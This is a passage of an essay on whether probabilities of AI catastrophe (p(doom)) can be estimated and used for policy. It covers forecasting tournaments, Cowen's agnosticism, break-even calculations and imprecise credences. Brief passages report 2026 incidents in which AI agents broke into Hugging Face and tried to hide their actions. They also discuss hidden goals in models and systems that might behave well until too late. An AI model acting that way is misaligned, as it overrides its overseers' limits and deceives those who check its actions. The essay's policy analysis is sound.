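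Even the figure of 1,400 overstates how hard it is to catch the kind of forecaster Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities below 1% average 0.5%, so G exaggerates them about twofold on average. Forecaster A might be exaggerating ten-thousandfold, which is much easier to detect. Suppose A gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If A's forecasts were right, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If every event had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be almost 100%. The result therefore favours one in a million over 1% by a likelihood ratio of about 20.

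The events have to be unrelated. If all 300 questions are about countries defaulting on their debts, a single good year for the world economy could make every answer "no". The test also can't show that B is right, because 300 events that didn't happen fit a probability of one in 10,000 about as well as one in a million. Ruling out one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 questions.

Asking forecasters enough questions about rare events can therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt whether forecasting skill carries over to AI, and this calculation doesn't resolve that doubt. A forecaster who did well on 300 questions about coups, dam failures and bankruptcies would have shown good judgment about rare events in general, but not an understanding of superhuman AI.

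### Reasons to expect exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. A high p(doom) can also show commitment to the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule should choose the higher end of their range, because giving 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. But the forecast with the best expected score is the average, which can be well below the top of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the average is 0.37%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the rule rewards the average, but suggest that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by a belief.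 A government should still prefer the average, because if it faced 10,000 dangers like this one, it should expect about 37 of them to happen, not the 10 that the median implies.

Their concern about reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, is more convincing. Now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters in future tournaments can use them to guess what everyone else will say. The estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

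Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive, but they don't discuss them because they think advocates who use high estimates to justify restrictions should have to defend those estimates. That may be a fair rule for public debate, but it's a bad rule for estimating a probability, because correcting only for exaggeration makes the estimate too low if there are errors in both directions.

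### Replies from forecasters and readers

Molly Hickman's main reply is that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Twenty-three NATO officers gave widely varying percentages when asked what phrases such as "almost certainly" and "probably not" meant. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample in which numbers didn't help. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they say is about a thousand times too high for that label. But this example supports Hickman at least as well, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word.

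Hickman also values forecasts as a way to follow changes in opinion. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman argues that estimates of AI risk can similarly change as models pass new tests or governments pass new laws, and that people can see who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress and trust them less.

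Hickman makes a good case for short-range forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept many of those. The Ukraine question had an answer within eleven weeks, and everyone could watch the troops gathering. An estimate of AI extinction could rise just as smoothly from 34% to 70% and be wrong throughout. Scoring forecasts of AI progress would help most if it tested the reasons behind an extinction estimate, for example by showing that AI had improved faster than someone's low estimate assumed.

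Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, raised a more serious objection in the comments. If nobody can estimate the risk, they asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk? The essay also recommends policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and one reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

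Narayanan and Kapoor's test requires a policy to be helpful even if no AI catastrophe would ever occur. Any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe fails, however likely the catastrophe is, just as a fire extinguisher isn't helpful in a building that never catches fire. Policies that pass must be justified by other benefits, such as better cybersecurity, so the danger of extinction has no influence on which policies qualify. A government that followed the test strictly would choose policies as if the risk were zero, even if it said the risk was unknown.

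Another reader argues that even a reliable p(doom) wouldn't be enough. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the probability of extinction could be low because people would try to deflect it and might well succeed. It would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because the probability was low. Scientists can at least calculate what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened. It's harder to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, since companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that work.

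Probabilities can be useful for AI policy when they estimate how much a policy would change the risk. A government deciding whether to license AI developers can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether licensing would lower the risk to 9% or, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, raise it. It needs two conditional estimates, one with licensing and one without. These are no easier to make than p(doom), but they bear directly on the decision, and people who disagree about p(doom) may agree on whether licensing would raise or lower it.

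### Narayanan and Kapoor since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view of the probabilities. *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter, still lists the 2024 essay among their foundational work. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, repeats the argument and adds that nobody can reliably estimate the costs and benefits of the policies either.

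The 2025 essay also calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative risk". Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out an impact. By contrast, they think a 10% chance of nuclear war would mostly reflect that the future is still open. The asteroid is an awkward example for critics of speculative probabilities, because astronomers published the probability of an impact, revised it almost daily and used powerful telescopes to find out more. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the astronomers had a tested way of calculating it. Still, the example shows that a speculative risk can deserve urgent investigation,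 and the essay does call for more research on AI risks.

Instead of cost-benefit calculations, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Most of the policies they list, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help on almost any view of AI. They also favour some policies, such as encouraging companies to release open models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

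A government deciding whether to encourage or ban open models has to rely on a rough idea of the probability of uncontrollable superintelligence, even if it refuses to write down a number. Open models can't be the safer choice on both views of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge when they say that compromise between the two camps is unlikely to succeed. Encouraging open models is a bet that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for this to be worthwhile, and banning them is the opposite bet.

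The events of 2026 changed some of their other views. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology that September after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want much more investment in AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

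Their attitude to extinction itself is less clear. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan included existential threats among several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. But AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) raises the possibility that warnings of extinction are sincere but "simply wrong". The 2024 arguments support only the claim that the probabilities are unreliable, which is much weaker than the claim that the warnings are wrong.

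### Enough evidence to believe and enough to act

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and they must decide when it is strong enough. He thought the strength required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A drug company should demand very strong evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, while a factory can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

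Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to other people. Many forecasters of AI catastrophe would like to do the same, reporting 3% and letting the government decide whether 3% is tolerable. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 3% has accepted the claim that the evidence supports 3%, and that claim could be mistaken too.

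Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that researchers make such judgments much earlier, when they decide what their data are. She examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts looking at the same slides of rat livers had disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and classifying a borderline slide meant risking either a false alarm or a missed danger. The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case for AI. AI as Normal Technology reports that the AI safety community largely saw it as a failure to give the agents the right goals, whereas security specialists saw it as a company's failure to take basic precautions. Anyone compiling a record of dangerous AI behaviour for a government has to decide how to classify such a case before estimating a probability from the record.

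Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. The horror of extinction may be a good reason to act on a probability of 1%, but it isn't a reason to raise the estimate to 10%, just as the cost of regulation isn't a reason to lower it to 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in 2001 of how caution can lead people to opposite assumptions. When a company plans a toll bridge, cautious accountants assume half the expected traffic, while cautious engineers assume ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy lorries. Similarly, a cautious forecaster may refuse to predict a dramatic outcome, while a cautious regulator with the same evidence prepares for one.

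Narayanan and Kapoor also accept weaker evidence for some actions. They say nobody can yet be certain that AI will give cyberattackers an advantage over defenders, but that there is enough evidence to justify urgent action. They also accept expected-value calculations about pandemics. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2019 report that warned a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments mostly failed to prepare, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was wrong.

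Someone could defend treating AI extinction differently from pandemics for two separate reasons. Pandemics have happened many times, which makes estimates of their probability more reliable. Preparing for one also restricts hardly anyone's freedom, so the estimate doesn't have to be very reliable. The second reason also applies to some precautions against AI extinction, such as paying researchers to look for hidden goals in AI models, but the first does not. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building up governments' ability to oversee AI. It starts from a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and adds that the necessary institutions will take years to build. Someone could accept that argument without having any particular p(doom).

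### Who should have to prove what

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers call for extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a policy extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification they demand. They consider US export controls on advanced chips a modest measure by this standard, but think it would be much more extreme to let the government decide, through licensing, which models companies can release.

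This sliding scale is an improvement on the 2024 principle that governments shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that companies will keep superhuman AI under control. If the companies go ahead and are wrong, the people who die won't have agreed to the risk. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, even though this delays some good medicines. A defender of AI restrictions can ask why AI companies should face a lower standard when some of their own researchers think the technology could kill everyone.

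Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is the history of encryption. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The feared harm sounded plausible, and the restrictions could have prevented a great deal of good. Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions on AI would need constant tightening, because the methods for building AI are widely known and openly available models are only months behind the best. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

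The encryption example is good evidence about the harm restrictions can do, but it is less informative about extinction, because the government could relax its encryption rules when they turned out to be a mistake, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. But Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency powers over AI might become permanent, so a government can't assume that it will be able to undo a restriction either. Proponents of a drastic policy should have to give evidence that the danger is real, that the policy would work, and that it would not make matters worse. A high p(doom) is only weak evidence that the danger is real, and it is not evidence about the policy's effects.

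Forecasters should also explain where their numbers come from. In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% spread around the world within days. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone asked what it was based on, because people assumed that those who build the technology knew best. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which draws on years of scrutinizing environmental predictions, argues that critics should examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind such seemingly precise figures. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar demand of forecasters in 2024. When forecasters publish the steps behind an estimate, as Carlsmith did, a government can at least see which steps it would have to accept.

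### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, AI may improve so quickly that it is too late to prepare.

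*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It compares this to how tobacco companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence. If a company doesn't have to report dangerous behaviour, the public record may look reassuring because nobody outside has seen the test results. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report what AI systems do.

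Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), are more confident that evidence should guide policy, but they also want policy to generate evidence. Their proposals include greater transparency from companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed similar "evidence-seeking policies" in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. So people with very different views of AI risk support many of the same first steps, none of which requires agreement on p(doom). But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers, even though both camps wanted it.

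The remaining disagreement, over what governments should do while the evidence is coming in, depends largely on whether a catastrophe would give any warning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect danger to grow gradually. They think the incidents of 2026 support this, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If future systems also fail in small and visible ways first, governments can reasonably demand fairly strong evidence before imposing drastic restrictions.

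The incidents are weaker support than they look, because people are much more likely to discover agents that hide badly than agents that hide well. They do show that people discover some dangerous behaviour early, which makes rules for reporting it more valuable, but they can't show that people will discover the most dangerous behaviour early. Someone who thinks a capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it has a reason to act on weaker evidence, since on that view strong evidence wouldn't appear until the catastrophe.

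## When declining to estimate is an error

A government that waits for better evidence assumes that evidence could eventually show how dangerous AI is. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee where a radical new technology will lead, even after long debate. If he is right, that may be a good reason not to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. But someone who declines to estimate it still has to decide what to do about AI, and their decision may make sense only if the risk is small.

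### Cowen's case

Cowen sets out his argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He expects AI to overturn most people's arrangements, and says most Americans are unprepared for radical change because they have lived through so little of it.

Cowen's examples of earlier upheavals are fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. Nobody who saw the first printed books foresaw that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He still thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. He accepts that people can forecast the near future imperfectly, but he recommends "radical agnosticism" about anything later, which he takes to mean that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also sees no point in debating worried people on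 their own terms.

Cowen also distrusts the process of reasoning about the future from scratch. He argues that it's easier to destroy than to create, and that a story in which everything blows up is easier to tell than one in which millions of people adapt and keep things working. So he thinks the longer people reason this way, the more pessimistic they become and the more they suffer from what he calls an "illusion of predictability".

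The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study roughly tests Cowen's theory that arguing about AI risk makes people more pessimistic. After eight weeks of argument, the concerned group had become somewhat less worried and the sceptics had hardly changed their views. Cowen's theory would predict more pessimism, though he was describing people who talk themselves into worry, and these participants had opponents to answer. Even if he is right about the bias, it doesn't support agnosticism. If arguing makes people more pessimistic whether or not the danger is real, their added pessimism isn't evidence of danger, and they should return to the probability they held before they started.

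Cowen imagines critics asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that AI at least has benefits, including help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. He sees no case for waiting and getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that people should "take the plunge". He still supports alignment research, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

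### Is this the safe uncertainty fallacy?

Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that things will be fine because nobody can predict them. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that people used to reason this way about when powerful AI would arrive, and that things sometimes happen soon even when you have no idea when to expect them. He looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and rejects every version he can think of.

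Cowen may mean that hardly anything kills everyone, so the risk starts very low and only a strong argument could raise it. Alexander replies that Cowen would have to explain why AI belongs with past inventions and not with, for example, new and more intelligent species. Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, but that makes it a 1% risk only if all hundred are equally likely. Or Cowen may mean that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no study of whether the new virus could spread between people, announced that there was no evidence it could, and used this to oppose quarantines, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

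Alexander leaves out most of Cowen's reasons for going ahead with AI, and they suggest a better argument. If AI is just as likely to cause a catastrophe whether or not the United States slows down, the size of the risk doesn't matter to that decision. Cowen can then recommend going ahead without claiming that things will be fine.

This argument doesn't commit the fallacy, but it isn't agnostic, because it depends on forecasts that negotiations would fail and that the benefits could be immense. Cowen even expects radical technological change to do considerably more good than harm. If nobody in 1450 could foresee the effects of printing, it's hard to see how he can know this. The argument also works only if slowing down would make almost no difference to the risk. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% might justify a long delay.

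Cowen comes close to the fallacy when he calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility" that shouldn't impress anyone. Someone who is agnostic about the risk has no basis for calling it "distant". Alexander asks whether the word means 33%, 5–10% or 1%. He suspects that Cowen wants the phrase to suggest both that the risk is above zero and that nobody should worry about it, without checking whether any number fits both. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", which is just as hard to interpret, since someone could truthfully say it whether they put the risk at 0.01% or 40%.

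### The probability behind a choice

Readers can check such phrases by working out how low the probability would have to be for the speaker's choices to make sense. Suppose a precaution costs C and would cut the risk of catastrophe by a share f. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, and L the loss if it happens. The precaution prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, so it is worth buying if this is more than C. Someone who refuses it because it isn't worth the money is therefore committed to

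p < C / (fL)

If a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1% ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion). Someone who rejects the precaution on this basis is treating the probability as below 0.1%, so they can't also say they have no idea whether it is 0.01% or 10%.

| Cost of the precaution | Cut in the risk | Loss if catastrophe happens | Refusing implies a probability below |
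|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 trillion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.01% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 trillion | 10% |

A loss of $100 trillion is roughly one year of world economic output, or $12,500 for each of eight billion people, which is a very low price for a life. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than that must put its probability even lower to justify refusing a precaution. But we can infer very little about someone's estimate from their refusing the trillion-dollar precaution, because even a person who puts the risk at 9% could refuse it.

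By the same arithmetic, someone who supports a precaution only because it reduces the risk implicitly assumes that the probability of catastrophe is *above* C/(fL). A campaigner who wants the world to spend $5 trillion to cut the risk by 10% assumes that the probability is more than 50%, or that the loss would be much greater than $100 trillion.

#### When a refusal implies nothing

People often refuse precautions for reasons that have nothing to do with the size of the risk. They may doubt that the precaution works. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 40% chance of raising it by 5%, the expected cut is 4%, and the limit in the first row rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. If they expect the precaution to do more harm than good, as Cowen seems to expect of slowing American AI, they can refuse it whatever the probability of catastrophe.

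They may also have a better use for the money. If another project would return $5 for every dollar spent, the $10 billion has to prevent $50 billion of expected loss to match it, so the limit rises to 0.5%. Or they may want to wait a year for better information, which is reasonable if the precaution would still work then.

Some people object to a measure on principle. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to address a risk that is far from certain. Someone who counts lost freedom as a harm can add it to C. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government has no right to impose some restrictions, and a person can reject a measure for that reason without implying anything about p.

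The formula gives the probability that would justify a decision, which may not be the probability the person believes. Many people have never compared the two. The formula is most useful for catching inconsistent decisions. Suppose a government rejects a precaution for reasons that hold only if the risk is below 1%, then bans a profitable AI system for reasons that hold only if the risk is above 5%. No single probability justifies both decisions, even though each may sound sensible by itself.

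The formula also helps Cowen's case, because his grants for alignment research suggest that he doesn't treat the risk as zero. They don't imply much more. He describes alignment as the kind of work people do to improve any technology, so he could support it even if he thought extinction was impossible.

### Good reasons not to give a number

Someone asked for their p(doom) can reasonably refuse until they know what "doom" means and by when. A person might put extinction by 2035 at 0.5% and permanent loss of control by 2100 at 15%, and either number given alone as their p(doom) would mislead some people. The ambiguity is a reason to ask for a precise definition, but it doesn't justify refusing once one is given.

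A number is also unnecessary if no decision depends on it. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of AI extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Either median justifies buying the precaution that breaks even at 0.1%, so a government considering only that precaution does not need to know which group is right. It would need to know if it were considering a precaution that breaks even at 1%. Thorstad's figure of one in five million is low enough to justify refusing both precautions.

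#### Knight, Keynes and Popper

Some people decline because they think there is no probability to estimate. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, as insurers do with fires, from uncertainty, which they can't. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies a distinction between risk and uncertainty to AI catastrophe, but he doesn't treat uncertainty as reassuring. He argues that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give doom a higher probability than they might at first, because of how the layers of protection against it are related.

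*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites older versions of the objection. John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value unless they came from large amounts of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some questions there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, so uniqueness alone can't rule out a probability. No two elections are the same, but forecasters do much better than chance at predicting them.

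The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that social events lie on a scale from clocks, which are regular and predictable, to clouds, which are not, and many scholars of international relations put world politics at the cloudy end. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Future AI depends on future discoveries, so this is a serious objection to detailed forecasts, but a weaker one to rough forecasts. A chemist can estimate the chance that somebody will find a new antibiotic this decade without knowing what the molecule will be. However, the chemist can use the record of past antibiotics, and a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no evidence as good.

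A person persuaded by Knight, Keynes or Popper can suspend judgment, believing neither that catastrophe is likely nor that it is unlikely. This position is respectable but demanding, because someone who holds it can't call the risk distant or support a policy that makes sense only if the risk is low. If nobody can predict future discoveries, nobody can predict that researchers will discover how to control superhuman AI in time.

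### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suspending judgment completely is rarely necessary, because most people know enough to rule out some probabilities. They can instead hold what philosophers call an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The set works like a committee whose members each have an exact probability and update it correctly on new evidence. The person holds an opinion only where all the members agree. If the members' estimates of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 10%, the person believes catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads but has no view on whether it is more likely than 2%.

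The philosopher James Joyce argues that vague evidence requires a belief like this, because an exact probability would claim knowledge that nobody has. He imagines a coin with a completely unknown bias. Someone who wants exact probabilities might treat every bias as equally likely. It follows that in 100 tosses every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of fewer than 17 heads is

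17/101 ≈ 16.8%

A fair die has a 1/6 chance, or about 16.7%, of landing on one. This person must therefore think it a mistake to bet on that when they could bet on fewer than 17 heads for the same prize. Joyce doesn't believe ignorance about a coin could justify such a precise preference. It would be just as odd to insist that AI catastrophe is slightly more likely than drawing a particular card from a pack (1.9%).

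Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends exact probabilities with two bets on a claim H. Bet A wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who knows about both bets in advance is offered them one after the other. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever they believe about H.

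If p is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is favourable when p is below 60%, and bet B when p is above 40%, so a person with one exact probability always has a reason to take at least one of them. Now suppose a person's probability for H is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A might be worth anything from −$5 to +$12.50, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to +$10. If they may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in their range, they may refuse A, then refuse B, and miss the $5 that taking both bets guarantees. Elga thinks no plausible rule for imprecise credences prevents this, and concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities.

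Several philosophers disagree with Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, say his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga hasn't established his conclusion, and points out that imprecise models became popular because exact ones handle agnosticism badly. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, respond to Elga by defending a rule: choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Someone who applies this rule to each bet separately will reject both, since each could have a negative expected value. Someone who looks ahead and applies it to the pair will take both, because together they guarantee a profit of $5.

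Elga's critics seem right that a careful person can avoid his trap. But governments often make decisions separately, without looking ahead. The government that refused a precaution and then banned an AI system fell into a similar trap.

A range of probabilities can also fail to narrow as evidence arrives. Suppose there is strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 10. The committee member at 0.1% rises to 1%, and the member at 10% rises to 53%, so the range widens. If the range started as everything between 0 and 100%, it stays that way, because some members start so close to zero that the evidence barely moves them. Someone who begins by ruling nothing out may therefore never learn from evidence, unless they exclude some probabilities at the start, and they need a reason for where they draw the line.

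#### Deciding with a range

Many decisions require only a rough range. If a committee's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, every member will accept a precaution that breaks even at a 0.05% risk and reject one that breaks even at 20%. The decision is harder when the break-even point falls within the range. For example, a precaution that costs $100 billion and cuts the risk of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth breaks even at 1%.

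Sahlin and Weirich's rule is to compare the options using the worst probability for each, which here is 10%. At that probability, the expected loss is $10 trillion without the precaution and $9.1 trillion with it, including its cost, so buying it is the better choice. Buying is also the better choice under minimax regret, which compares the most that each option could waste. Buying the precaution wastes $90 billion if the risk is 0.1%, while refusing it wastes $900 billion if the risk is 10%.

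Neither rule supports doing nothing because the probability is unknown. For someone whose range is 0 to 100%, Sahlin and Weirich's rule would justify spending up to $10 trillion on the same 10% cut. Cowen could answer that refusing AI might be disastrous too, if people later need it to stop a pandemic or a war. That is a fair objection to looking only at the worst case, because every option could then end in disaster. But to choose between them, he would have to say which disaster is more likely.

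### What exact numbers add

Alexander thinks people should usually give a single number even when they know very little. In Astral Codex Ten, he defends probabilities for one-off events by imagining a team of experts who report that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would apply to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though reaching Andromeda would require breaking what look like ironclad laws of physics. The team could invent more phrases to separate these cases, but percentages would separate them without making readers guess what each phrase means.

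Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better in the long run than one who chose numbers at random. So if they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, Alexander sees no reason not to call that the chance of impeachment. Anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

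This is convincing for impeachments, because Samotsvety's record shows that their numbers have these properties, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but he still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. He may be right, but a clear number can still be inaccurate.

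Friedman and colleagues tested whether exact numbers are also more accurate than vague ones. They begin with a serious misunderstanding from 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable.

The team used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. To imitate forecasts expressed in words, they sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories and replaced each one with the middle of its category. With three categories, for example, anything below a third becomes 16.7%. Then they measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

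| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories from official US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three categories (low, medium, high) | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two categories (likely, unlikely) | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

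Rounding increases the superforecasters' errors so much partly because their original errors were so small. If someone forecasts 2% and the event doesn't happen, their squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7% makes that error about 70 times larger. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that vague scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

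This matters for AI because most of the disagreement over extinction falls within one category. With seven equal categories, the lowest covers everything up to 14%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would both be rounded to about 7%, erasing the eightfold difference between them.

The results for that lowest category are mixed, however. Rounding made the superforecasters' lowest forecasts 32% less accurate at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the lowest forecasts more accurate at the median, by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the logarithmic score. Many ordinary forecasters had apparently been too confident that unlikely events wouldn't happen. So the difference between 0.1% and 3% can be informative when the forecaster has a proven ability to judge rare events, but most people who publish a p(doom) haven't shown that ability.

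Friedman and colleagues also warn that people made these forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, and that the data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The study refutes the general claim that politics is too complicated for exact probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 6% chance.

### Potatoes and lower bounds

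Putting a number on a probability sometimes adds nothing. Carlsmith imagines someone demanding to know the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The other person says it is very low. When pressed for a number, they say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. The questioner concludes that they must be reasoning badly, because their estimate has become billions of times higher without any new evidence.

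Carlsmith thinks the questioner is being silly, and the formula for break-even probabilities helps explain why. Even if a potato presidency would cost $100 trillion, spending one dollar to prevent it would be worthwhile only at a probability above one in 10^14. Both answers are so far below this that switching from one to the other should never change what anyone does, so the questioner needed to know only that the probability was "very low". Carlsmith thinks rough probabilities of AI doom are worth debating, and they differ from the potato case because moving from 0.05% to 5% would change which precautions are worth paying for.

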